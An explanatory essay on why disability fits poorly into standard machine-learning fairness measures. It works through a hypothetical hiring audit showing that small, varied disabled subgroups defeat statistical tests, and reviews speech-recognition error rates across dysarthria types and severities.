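# Why disability differs from other protected characteristics in fairness analysis for machine learning

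## Protected attributes, fairness measures and the meaning of disability

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by country. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* protects nine, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, Binns and Kirkham (2021) distinguish two main kinds of discrimination under the Act. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of the characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, such as a demand for inflexible working hours, unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Binns and Kirkham think indirect discrimination is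 perhaps more relevant to artificial intelligence, because a program can apply the same rule to everyone and still disadvantage one group. A person who brings a claim need only show that the rule has this effect, not explain why.

Fairness analysis addresses this concern statistically, by checking whether a machine learning system treats some groups of people worse than others. Knowing where the system's rules come from helps explain why it might do so.

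### How a model learns

The rules of a machine learning model are derived from examples rather than written by hand. Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. Its engineers collect 10,000 old applications, turn each into a row of numbers (years of experience, test score, months since the last job) and attach the recruiter's decision. A learning program starts with arbitrary weights for these numbers and predicts a decision for each row. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring its predictions closer to the recruiters' decisions. The final weights are the model, which the employer can use on applicants no recruiter has reviewed.

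This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for past decisions from bad ones. If recruiters used to pass over disabled applicants, a model that imitates them well will do the same. The procedure also favours common cases, because it reduces overall error. If 20 of the 10,000 applicants have an unusual kind of record, the model can get all 20 wrong and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The numbers may also be proxies, meaning recorded information that stands in for something missing from the record, as a gap in employment may stand in for illness.

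Analysts check whether a system works equally well for different groups. A speech recogniser, for example, should transcribe women as accurately as men. They also check whether a system that hands out benefits, such as interviews or loans, distributes them fairly. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, an essay from IBM's accessibility research group, Shari Trewin (2018) calls the first "algorithmic" fairness and the second "allocative" fairness. One test of allocative fairness is whether different groups receive benefits at equal rates, but there are others.

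### Measures of fairness

A hypothetical example can illustrate most of the definitions. A company receives applications from 200 men and 100 women, and its model shortlists 40 of the men and 10 of the women.

*Statistical parity* requires the model to select from both groups at the same rate. The model fails this test because it selects 20% of the men and 10% of the women; with 40 men on the shortlist, parity would require 20 women. The *impact ratio* expresses the same gap as one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group. For the women it is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5, where 1 would mean parity. An analyst can calculate both measures from the shortlist and each applicant's group, without knowing who could do the job.

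*Equal error rates* compare how often the model is wrong about each group. Suppose 50 of the men and 25 of the women could do the job well, and everyone on the shortlist was among them. If the model missed 10 of the capable men and 15 of the capable women, its error rates were 20% for men and 60% for women. An analyst can also compare the share of unsuitable people whom the model lets through, which here is zero for both groups. A model can therefore have equal rates of one kind of error and unequal rates of the other. For a speech recogniser, the usual error rate is the share of words it gets wrong, which might be 5% for one group of speakers and 30% for another.

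Two of the best-known findings about unfair models concern errors of this sort. Trewin cites COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, which was more likely to produce errors that counted against release for black prisoners than for white ones. She also cites face-analysis systems with much higher error rates for black women than for white men. IBM cut that gap in its own system roughly tenfold by balancing the training data.

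Error rates are hard to measure in hiring because an employer seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Equal error rates can also conflict with parity. If only 10 of the 100 women had been capable, against 50 of the 200 men, a model that made no errors would shortlist 10% of the women and 25% of the men, giving an impact ratio of 0.4. The company would have to use its own judgment, because no calculation can show which measure matters more.

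*Individual fairness* does without groups. It is the requirement that people who are alike in what matters for the task get similar outcomes. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, the computer scientists who proposed it in 2012, made it exact by means of a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, measured with the task in mind. If M(x) is the chance that the model selects x, the rule in its simplest form is

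|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose two applicants score 82 and 80 on a test and the company sets the distance between them at 0.02. Their chances of an interview may then differ by at most two percentage points, so a model that gives one a 70% chance and the other 40% breaks the rule. The hard part is defining the distance, d, because somebody has to decide which differences between people are relevant and how much each should count.

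The simplest approach is to leave the protected attribute out of the data, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*. The company deletes the column that records sex. But suppose that 30 of the 100 women and 6 of the 200 men once took more than a year away from work, and that the model has learned to reject anyone with such a gap. It will reject 30% of the women and 3% of the men for that reason, even with no record of anybody's sex. Without the column, the company also cannot calculate the impact ratio that would reveal the problem.

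### Four definitions of disability

Every group measure depends on a column that sorts people into groups. For disability, what goes into that column depends on which of several official definitions is used. The main international treaty is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*. The definition in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the US civil rights law of 1990, is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The UK definition is in section 6 of the *Equality Act 2010*. American statisticians mostly rely on six yes-or-no questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. The U.S. Census Bureau lists these questions in *How Disability Data are Collected from The American Community Survey*.

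| Source | Who counts as disabled | Past or presumed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention | People with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments which, together with barriers, may hinder their full participation in society on an equal basis | No specific provision in the definition |
| ADA (US) | Anyone with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits one or more major life activities | A record of such an impairment counts, and so does being regarded as having one |
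| Equality Act (UK) | Anyone with a physical or mental impairment that has a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities | A past disability counts |
| American Community Survey | Anyone with a "yes" to at least one of six questions: serious difficulty hearing; seeing, even with glasses; walking or climbing stairs; or difficulty concentrating, remembering or deciding; bathing or dressing; doing errands alone | Present difficulties only |

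The wording of the definition matters most in borderline cases. Congress widened the ADA in 2008, partly to undo Supreme Court decisions that had narrowed it. Under the amended text in the U.S. Code, trouble with a major bodily function, such as the immune system or normal cell growth, is enough to qualify as a disability. A condition in remission counts if it would be limiting when active. Courts must also ignore the benefit a person gets from medication, hearing aids, artificial limbs or assistive technology (such as screen readers or dictation tools), though not the benefit of ordinary glasses. Someone who hears well with a hearing aid can therefore have a disability in US law and still truthfully answer "no" to a U.S. Census Bureau survey question about serious difficulty hearing. The legal and statistical definitions diverged in 2008, when the Bureau also introduced the survey's current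 questions. It did so because the older questions dealt with specific conditions, and specialists had come to prefer questions about what people can and cannot do.

British law ties disability more closely to normal day-to-day activities. A warehouse worker whose heart condition stops him from lifting heavy stock does not qualify as disabled on that ground alone, because lifting heavy stock is not a normal day-to-day activity. He probably does qualify if he also cannot lift a chair. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, people share the protected characteristic of disability only if they have the same disability, so a blind applicant and an applicant with epilepsy do not share it. An analyst who compares "disabled" with "non-disabled" applicants is therefore grouping people whom the Act, for this purpose, treats separately.

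### How many people are disabled

Measured by the six questions, 45.8 million Americans had a disability in 2024, or 13.7% of the civilian population living outside institutions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026). The share rises steeply with age. It was 33.5% among people aged 65 and over in 2025, down from 40.5% in 2008, according to Newsroom America's *Share of Older Adults With Disabilities Fell at All Education Levels* (2026).

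The legal definition gives a much larger number. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the Social Security Administration, counts everyone who answered "yes" to any of the six questions, plus everyone who has ever had cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression, four conditions that US regulations give as examples of limits on bodily functions. This raises the rate among people aged 18 to 64 from 11% to roughly 27%, or about 33 million more people. Fewer than 40% of those who had ever had one of the four conditions had answered "yes" to any question. The 27% is a rough figure because no single survey covers all four conditions, so the economist had to combine several and estimate how far the conditions overlap, but the gap is too wide to be explained by errors in that estimate. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 34% of people on one or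 both of the Social Security Administration's disability benefit schemes answered "no" to all six questions.

The permitted answers also affect the measured disability rate. The Washington Group on Disability Statistics' *Disability in the United States* (2025) uses six similar questions with four graded answers, and counts only people who report "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all". That gives 8.3% of US adults in 2024, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 13.7% because it is adjusted to the age profile of the world's population. The Census Bureau planned to switch to these questions, which could have cut its estimated disability rate by about 40%, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. Counting people who reported "some difficulty" as well would have raised the rate to 31.7%, according to Newsday. The bureau dropped the plan in February 2024 after receiving more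 than 12,000 public comments, most of which expressed concern about the disability questions.

Even identical questions produce different disability rates in different surveys. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* reports a rate of 11.1% for adults under 65 in the 2023 American Community Survey and 16.2% in a 2020 national survey on drug use and health. People may be more willing to report a difficulty when the rest of the questionnaire is about health. McKnight's reported that a telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that more than one in four adults had a disability in 2022. That survey also uses the six questions, according to the University of New Hampshire's *2023 Annual Disability Statistics Supplement* (2023).

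The count may soon change again because federal officials plan to shorten the National Health Interview Survey, the main US health survey. Some advocates and researchers told the Associated Press that the shorter version could misclassify up to a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, as not disabled. Stobbe (2026) reports in *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* that officials expect milder cuts than those proposed earlier. Anyone checking a hiring system therefore has no settled benchmark. If 11% of an employer's applicants were disabled, the pool would look representative of working-age adults by the Census Bureau's count, but disabled people would look heavily underrepresented by the broader legal one.

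### The medical and social models

The definitions draw on two models of disability. In the medical model, disability belongs to the person, whose body or mind works differently from the norm, and the remedy is treatment or a device. The social model separates the impairment, which is the physical, sensory, cognitive or mental condition, from the disability, which arises when the impairment meets barriers in the surroundings. For example, steps disable a wheelchair user, and a ramp removes that disability without changing the impairment. The preamble to the United Nations convention follows the social model and counts other people's attitudes among the barriers. The American and British statutes start from the impairment and its effects, which is closer to the medical model, though the American category of people "regarded as" impaired depends on what others believe. The choice of model affects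 how disability is recorded in machine learning data. Under the medical model, it could be a column filled in once for each person. Under the social model, one online test may disable a blind applicant who uses a screen reader while a better-built test does not, so the correct entry would change with the test.

### The claim under examination

Trewin argued in 2018 that fairness for disabled people is in many cases a different problem from fairness by age, gender or race. She thought the greatest difference was the variety of disability. Disability takes so many forms, and people adapt to it in so many ways, that a model may have too few similar cases to learn from. She added that many disabled people do not tell employers, institutions or systems that they are disabled, because disclosure can lead to discrimination.

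## A shortlist of 20 from 1,000 applicants: standard fairness tests applied to disability

Trewin illustrates her argument with an imaginary job vacancy that attracts 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. Everyone takes an online test of their knowledge of the field, and a machine learning system uses the test results, CVs and application letters to suggest 20 people for interview. Five of the disabled applicants use assistive technology, such as a magnifier or a screen reader. The test does not work fully with this technology, so these five take longer to answer. If the system has learned to treat slow answers as a sign of weak knowledge, it may reject all five, however much they know.

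Readers of the example know from the start that the test is at fault, but an auditor would have only the applicants' data and the 20 shortlisted names. The auditor would need a measure sensitive enough to identify the five applicants from these.

### Outliers and overfitting

A data set can record sex in a column with two or three values, but disability does not fit in such a column because one person may have several impairments, each may be mild or severe, and many change over time. Even a narrow label covers people with little in common. Trewin quotes a saying from the autism community: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." Many disabled people are therefore outliers, cases that lie far from the rest of the data.

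Engineers often discard outliers as noise before training, and a test that took three times as long as usual can look like a recording error. Keeping such records helps only a little, because the model has so few to learn from. Suppose the company's old files include five people who used assistive technology, and that half of all such people would do the job well. By chance, a sample of five will contain at most one good performer or at least four in 37.5% of cases. A model flexible enough to fit those five closely would treat this accident of the sample as a general pattern and apply it to the next such applicant, which statisticians call overfitting. Engineers guard against overfitting by preferring simpler models, but a simpler model will score the five by whatever pattern fits the other 995, for whom slow answers may indicate weak knowledge.

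IBM could narrow the gap in its face-analysis system by balancing the training data. Trewin thinks this is much harder for disability because there are so many forms and degrees to balance. In *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) report examples from a workshop of 40 disability advocates, researchers and practitioners. One participant had a friend who uses a wheelchair and propels it backwards with their feet. A self-driving car has to recognise that person, yet a large collection of wheelchair pictures might show nobody moving that way. Similarly, a deaf applicant may be the first person to apply to a firm through a sign language interpreter, and the firm's records would then contain no examples of such applicants.

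These examples are illustrations, because Trewin's essay reports no experiment measuring how much worse a model performs on disabled outliers. The size of the effect must depend on the model and its training data. The arithmetic in her hiring example is easier to check.

### Leaving disability out of the data

Under fairness through unawareness, the company would not record who is disabled. It probably follows this rule already, since the ADA bars US employers from asking applicants about their disabilities. This protects some of the 50. An applicant whose epilepsy is well controlled may take the test at an ordinary speed and leave the condition out of the letter, so the system has no evidence of it that could lower their score.

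The five assistive-technology users get no such protection, because the test time is still in the data and acts as a proxy for their disability. Statistical parity and the other group measures require disability labels, which are missing from the data, so anyone who applies these measures here has to assume that the company has the labels.

### Parity for disabled applicants as a whole

The overall selection rate is 2% (20 of 1,000), so statistical parity requires one of the 50 disabled applicants to be on the shortlist. If one is, the system has selected 1 of 50 disabled applicants and 19 of 950 others. Both rates are exactly 2%, and the impact ratio is 1.

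The result would look the same if the five assistive-technology users had no chance of being selected. The successful disabled applicant could come from the other 45, whose selection rate would then be 2.2%. Trewin warns more generally that a test on the aggregate may conceal discrimination against subgroups.

Parity is also an unstable measure at this scale. If the shortlist included no disabled applicants, the impact ratio would fall from 1 to 0, and if it included two, the ratio would rise to about 2.1. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the company's result can depend on a single applicant. A system that chose 20 applicants at random would leave out all 50 disabled applicants about 36% of the time. The rule can therefore clear a system that shuts out assistive-technology users and flag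 one that treats everyone alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on measuring fairness for small groups, also argues that the four-fifths rule can both miss real disparities and produce false ones.

Trewin also objects that parity ignores genuine differences between groups, so it does not guarantee that the best-qualified people get the interviews. This problem would remain even with a million applicants. Disabled applicants could lose out too, because one place would be too few if those who applied were unusually well qualified.

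A test for equal error rates would answer that objection because it compares only people who could do the job. But suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants could do it well, including three of the five assistive-technology users. A shortlist of 20 must miss at least 280 of the 300, or 93%. The system misses all three capable assistive-technology users, or 100%, which is only seven percentage points higher. A system with no bias against assistive-technology users would still miss all three about 81% of the time.

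### Counting assistive-technology users separately

The obvious repair is to look at the five on their own. Suppose all five have told the company what they use, and the auditor finds that none of them made the shortlist. To interpret this, the auditor needs to know how often it would happen under a fair system. If every applicant has a 2% chance of selection and the selections are independent, the chance that a group of n people all miss out is

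(1 − 0.02)ⁿ = 0.98ⁿ.

For five people this is 0.904. A perfectly fair system would leave out all five about 90% of the time, so their absence from the shortlist is almost no evidence of anything. (Fixing the list at exactly 20 names makes the selections slightly dependent on one another, but the figure still rounds to 90%.)

Statisticians conventionally start to doubt that chance explains a result when chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The table shows how large the group of assistive-technology users must be before selecting none of them would meet that threshold, if they remain five in every thousand applicants.

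| Assistive-technology users | Total applicants | Chance that a fair system selects none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 25 | 5,000 | 60% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 13% |
| 149 | 29,800 | 4.9% |

The company would need nearly 30,000 applicants, and would interview about 600 of them, before it could tell total exclusion from bad luck. Total exclusion is also the easiest harm to detect. Suppose instead that the system halved assistive-technology users' chances of selection, from 2% to 1%. Among 1,000 such users, a fair system would select about 20. It would select 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time, compared with about 79% for the biased system. An auditor would need 200,000 applicants to have that 79% chance of detecting the bias.

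Because disabilities vary, the auditor needs even more applicants. The online test might work with magnifiers and fail only with screen readers. If one applicant in a thousand uses a screen reader, the auditor needs 149,000 applicants to find 149 who do. An auditor who does not know in advance which group is disadvantaged has to check many. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fair system will fail at least one 64% of the time. To bring that back to about 5%, the auditor has to apply a much stricter standard to each group, which raises the number of people needed per group from 149 to 297. This supports Trewin's view that testing every possible disability subgroup is impractical.

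*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates similar minimums for other settings. It calls them resolution limits, the group sizes below which no disparity, however extreme, can count as statistical evidence. When a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected, to provide such evidence. The paper's test is stricter than the calculation above because it allows for unusually good outcomes as well as unusually bad ones. At the 98% rejection rate in Trewin's example, it would require about 180 assistive-technology users instead of 149.

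Their method can also establish little from five cases. For small groups, it begins with a neutral assumption about the selection rate and updates it with the data, but with only five cases the estimate reflects that assumption far more than the evidence. If all five users were rejected, the default settings would put their selection rate at about 14%, seven times the true average, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 46%.

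*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on audits under AI regulation, considers a system that fails 2% of the time for most people and 15% of the time for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, when the permitted limit is 5%. An audit of 400 random cases passes this system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it almost every time. The overall failure rate is well within the limit, so a larger audit, which measures that rate more precisely, makes the system look safer. To give the subgroup a guarantee of its own, the auditor would need about 31,200 cases.

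Small groups are also a problem outside disability. *KAISEN* (2026) audits models that predict medical risk, with subgroups defined by characteristics such as race and insurance status. In its simulations, an audit with 500 patients per group detected a five-percentage-point gap in error rates 9% of the time, and one with 8,000 per group detected it 73% of the time. None of the paper's 78 subgroups had 8,000 patients. The median had 308, and the smallest, black patients without insurance, had 30, which is still six times the number of Trewin's assistive-technology users.

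An auditor can get more evidence in two ways. A vendor that sells the same online test to many employers may well handle 30,000 applicants and could pool their results. An earlier, less selective stage is also more informative than the final shortlist. If half of all applicants pass the online test, the chance that five assistive-technology users all fail it by bad luck is one in 32, or about 3%, which is low enough to be suspicious. Both approaches depend on knowing who used assistive technology, and many applicants prefer not to tell an employer.

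### Comparing individuals

Individual fairness avoids the problem of labels because it compares two people without referring to a group. Trewin considers it promising for cases like this one, provided somebody can define the distance between two people fairly.

Suppose two applicants both scored 82 on the test and have six years of experience. One finished in 40 minutes, and the other used a screen reader and took 95. The system gives the first a 60% chance of an interview and the second a 10% chance. If the distance depends only on score and experience, it is zero for these two applicants, so the difference of 50 percentage points in their chances breaks the rule. An auditor can establish this from the two records without knowing that either applicant is disabled. If no matching pair exists, the auditor can copy one applicant's record, change only the test time and run the system again.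 The sample-size problem disappears because the auditor observes directly how the system responds to a change in its input, instead of inferring it from who happened to be shortlisted.

However, the result depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the company considers speed relevant to the job and adds 0.01 to the distance for every minute's difference in test time. The two applicants are now 0.55 apart, which is more than the 0.50 gap in their chances, so the same system passes. The company cannot decide mathematically whether speed should count. Trewin gives test-taking time as an example of how bias can enter the distance measure, and adds that every application needs its own measure.

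Leaving test time out may not be enough either. If a screen reader cannot describe the diagrams in some questions, an applicant who uses one and knows enough to score 82 may score 70. The measure will then treat this applicant as less knowledgeable than the other applicant, and will permit the system to do the same. A fair distance would compare what the two people know, but the company can observe that only through the faulty test.

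Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) also warn that requiring consistency uniformly can constrain predictions for some subgroups more than others, and so leave gaps between groups or even widen them. Their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, covers methods for use when group labels are missing.

### Methods designed for subgroups

Computer scientists had already begun to work on hidden subgroups when Trewin wrote. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a population split evenly by race and sex in which a system accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it passes every test on race or sex alone, yet it rejects every black woman. Trewin's shortlist has the same flaw despite its perfect impact ratio.

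Their solution is to check a very large collection of subgroups, formed from combinations of protected attributes, against a single limit. For a subgroup g, let α be its share of the population and β the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. The system is fair if, for every subgroup,

α × β ≤ γ,

where γ is a small number that the auditor chooses. Searching so many subgroups is a hard computational problem in the worst case, but Kearns and colleagues found that ordinary learning algorithms could do it well enough on a real data set about crime, with 18 protected attributes.

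In Trewin's example, assistive-technology users make up 0.5% of applicants and the gap in their selection rate is 2 percentage points, so excluding all of them gives an unfairness score of 0.0001 (0.005 × 0.02). A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), reports as a success that 1,300 rounds of training reduced the highest score of any subgroup from 0.028 to just under 0.0028. That score measured one type of error rather than selection rates, so it is only a rough guide to scale. At a 2% selection rate, a group that the system excluded completely would have to make up 14% of all applicants to score 0.0028.

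Kearns and colleagues deliberately multiply by the group's share, and they acknowledge that this lets an auditor ignore very small groups. Otherwise, an auditor who may define groups of any size after the fact could always find maximal unfairness in an imperfect system by grouping exactly the people it got wrong. Ferrara and colleagues cite the opposite worry, that small groups may go unprotected even when the system treats them very badly. Both points are correct, and no choice of γ removes the conflict between them. The method also needs the protected attributes on record, so an auditor cannot test for unfairness to assistive technology users if the data has no column for assistive technology.

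*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) offers a method that does not need such a column. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match outcomes, so that about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of doing well actually do well. The paper's stronger requirement, multicalibration, applies this test within every sufficiently large group that a simple enough calculation can pick out from the data. These groups need not be defined by a protected attribute. One could be "applicants with strong CVs who took more than an hour over the test", which would include many assistive-technology users without anyone having to identify them.

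This is the best reply to Trewin, but it can still fail on her example. Suppose 50 people fit that description. Five are assistive-technology users who each have a 60% chance of doing the job well, and 45 are slow for other reasons and have a 10% chance each. The average is 15%. A model that gives all 50 people a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated for the group, but its estimate is far too low for the five. Separating them would require a narrower group, which would again be too small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also set aside bias already in the data and address only bias that arises in learning from it. If the company's only record of who "did well" is whom its recruiters picked, a multicalibrated model will accurately reproduce the recruiters' preferences.

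Other methods search for the disadvantaged group while they train the model. Wang and colleagues describe one family, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that improves results for whichever group the model serves worst. That group may consist mainly of misclassified cases with nothing else in common, and the search is sensitive to outliers. A company could instead guess the missing labels from proxies such as slow answers, but Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make a system look more or less biased than it is.

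Methods that rely on recorded labels cannot work when the labels are missing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several ways to repair unfair models on US census survey data. When Tomar hid all the race and sex labels, these methods produced the ordinary, unrepaired model. Tomar also did not measure groups of fewer than 25 people, because estimates for them are unstable. That practice is sound, but it would exclude Trewin's five.

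A recent paper, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, builds this caution into training. It proposes a measure that counts only the part of a disparity that chance cannot explain, and a training method that penalises a model mainly for disparities of that kind. This is meant to stop engineers from sacrificing accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise. For the five assistive-technology users, the measure would be exactly zero and the training method would do almost nothing.

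### The online test itself

In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) reply directly to Trewin. They share many of her concerns but think fairness is the wrong frame. They argue that fairness methods treat bias as a flaw in how a system is built, which more representative data can fix, and ignore who has power over whom. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Better data might make it as accurate for girls and for children from ethnic minorities as for white boys. But the software would still strengthen psychiatrists' authority over autistic people and rest on the assumption that an early diagnosis is good for a child. Bennett and Keyes call it "highly dangerous" to centre the discussion of disability and AI on fairness, and want the discussion to centre on justice.

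Their criticism partly applies to the hiring example. The group measures all compare the online test's results across groups without examining the test itself, which is where the fault lies. The company could find that fault by asking one screen-reader user to try the test, and would not need 149. But this is hardly a reason to give up on fairness, since fairness in the ordinary sense requires a test that everyone can take on equal terms. Once the company had repaired the test, it would still need some way to check that assistive-technology users were getting interviews.

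## Speech recognition: one label, many kinds of speech

Speech recognition is easier to check than the hiring example, where an auditor could not tell which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Somebody can write down what a person said and count the words the software got wrong. Researchers have done this with recordings of more than a thousand disabled people, so they can now measure the effect of variety among disabled people, which Trewin could only argue for in 2018. Recognition errors matter in dictation, phone menus, voice-controlled homes and automatically transcribed video interviews.

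### Word error rate

The usual measure is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words the person said, S the number the software replaced with other words, D the number it left out and I the number it added.

Many recent results come from the Speech Accessibility Project, which collects disabled people's speech at the University of Illinois. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first competition and includes an example in which a speaker said five words, "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", replacing one word, for an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", replacing one word and omitting another, for an error rate of 40%. Despite its higher error rate, the second transcript is much easier to understand. It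 scored 90 out of 100 for preserved meaning, and the first scored 42.

Some researchers count wrong characters instead of wrong words. If the software writes "top" for "stop", the whole word is wrong, but only one of its four characters is. The Speech Accessibility Project made character error its main measure for its second competition because it agrees better with human judgment. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates, so the two are not comparable.

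### How different kinds of speech go wrong

Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS (a disease that progressively weakens the muscles) can all cause dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech from poor control of the speech muscles. Dysarthria sounds different in each condition. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, summarise the typical patterns. Cerebral palsy often causes imprecise consonants, distorted vowels and an irregular rhythm. People with ALS tend to speak slowly and with effort, in a breathy or strained voice. People with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly and in a monotone, and their words may run together.

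Imprecise consonants lead speech recognisers to replace one word with another. *EasyCall corpus* (2021), a paper on dysarthric voice commands, gives the example of a person who cannot pronounce "st" and so may say something close to "top" when they mean "stop". The recogniser then writes "top", which matches the sound but is not the word the speaker intended.

Speech recognisers are more likely to leave out words when speech is quiet. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. One version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, got 1.5% of words wrong in the normal readings and 11.5% in the whispered ones, and nearly all the additional errors were omitted words. The study did not set out to test disabled speakers, but Zheng and colleagues note that people with Parkinson's disease often have a breathy or even whispered voice.

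Stuttering adds sounds that the speaker did not intend. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 models on 3,430 samples of stuttered speech. One speaker meant to say "I had therapy" but repeated the start of "therapy" several times, and one model wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Drawn-out sounds caused the models the least trouble, and repeated fragments and phrases caused the most.

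A stuttered sentence also has two correct transcripts, one with the repetitions and one without. Someone dictating a letter wants the repetitions left out, while a speech therapist may need them. The best model for intended words got 13.9% of them wrong. The best model for writing down every repetition had an error rate of 17.2% on that task but ranked fifth on intended words. An auditor therefore has to know what the transcript is for before deciding which system best serves people who stutter.

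People who have been deaf since early childhood learn to talk without hearing their own voices clearly, which can affect pitch, timing and vowels, and they may leave out high-pitched consonants such as "s". Their speech muscles may work normally, so training a model on dysarthric speech may not help it recognise theirs. Trewin had only anecdotal evidence that recognisers do very badly with deaf speakers.

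### Error rates by condition and severity

Until recently, researchers had little dysarthric speech to test recognisers on. According to Zheng and colleagues, the largest suitable public collection in English from 2008 to 2023 contained 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Recognisers often performed very poorly on dysarthric speech. One of the two tested in *EasyCall corpus* had a word error rate of 61.9% for dysarthric speakers and 6.6% for healthy ones.

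The Speech Accessibility Project's first competition, at the 2025 Interspeech speech technology conference, used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke. The best freely available model used without further training, a version of Whisper, got 17.8% of words wrong on speakers who were not in the competition's training data. The winning team's model got 8.1% wrong. However, people with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech, because the project initially recruited only people with that condition. The final test had too few speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke for Zheng and colleagues to analyse those conditions separately.

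Moure and colleagues filled much of this gap by running 25 systems on 11,218 of the project's recordings, from 437 speakers. These are the results for a newer version of Whisper, again without further training.

| Condition | Speakers | Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7,504 | 8.3% |
| ALS | 70 | 1,594 | 18.2% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 358 | 26.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 1,762 | 34.8% |
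| All | 437 | 11,218 | 14.4% |

The overall figure does not represent any of the four conditions well. It is low because two-thirds of the recordings come from people with Parkinson's disease. If each condition were weighted equally, the average would be 21.8%.

Severity makes an even larger difference. Clinicians rated the recordings on a scale from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). Whisper's error rate was 5% for recordings with an average rating of about 1, 36% at about 3 and 48% at about 4. It reached 81% at about 5, but only ten recordings were that severe.

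Commercial services show the same pattern. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight of them in September 2025 on 732 recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. For mild dysarthria, the leading services got 1% to 2% of words wrong, about as good as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than 51% wrong. Results also varied widely within the "severe" label, with an average error rate across services of 49% for one speaker and 78% for another. Eight speakers are too few for precise estimates, and the severity labels came with the recordings rather than from a standard clinical test, but the difference between 2% and 51% is too large for these limitations to explain.

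### Comparison with race and gender

The best-known study of race and speech recognition is *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University. They tested five commercial systems, which on average got 35% of words wrong for black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Error rates were higher for men than for women, by about 11 percentage points among black speakers and 4 among white speakers.

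The racial gap was 16 points. Whisper's gap between people with Parkinson's disease and those with cerebral palsy was 26.5 points, and the commercial services' gap between mild and severe dysarthria was about 50. The comparison by severity is somewhat unfair, since a severe speech impairment is partly defined by being hard to understand. The comparison by condition is fairer, though still rough, because the studies used different systems and recordings. It suggests that differences among disabled speakers can exceed the racial gap that first made speech recognition a fairness issue. An auditor who compared only "disabled" with "non-disabled" speakers would miss these differences.

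### More varied training data

The most direct remedy is to train on the speech the model gets wrong. Engineers usually fine-tune an existing recogniser, which means continuing its training on thousands of new recordings with correct transcripts. They then test it on people whose recordings were not used in training.

Moure and colleagues fine-tuned Voxtral-Small, a model that processes both sound and text. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, used NVIDIA's recogniser Parakeet and a larger training set of about 950 hours from more than 1,100 speakers. They entered the project's second competition, which the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced as part of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The table shows error rates before and after fine-tuning.

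| Condition | Moure and colleagues: words wrong | Nguyen and colleagues: characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 7.5% → 3.7% | 7.5% → 4.8% |
| ALS | 18.3% → 5.9% | 8.6% → 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 25.7% → 15.2% | 14.7% → 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 34.7% → 18.0% | 20.4% → 8.5% |
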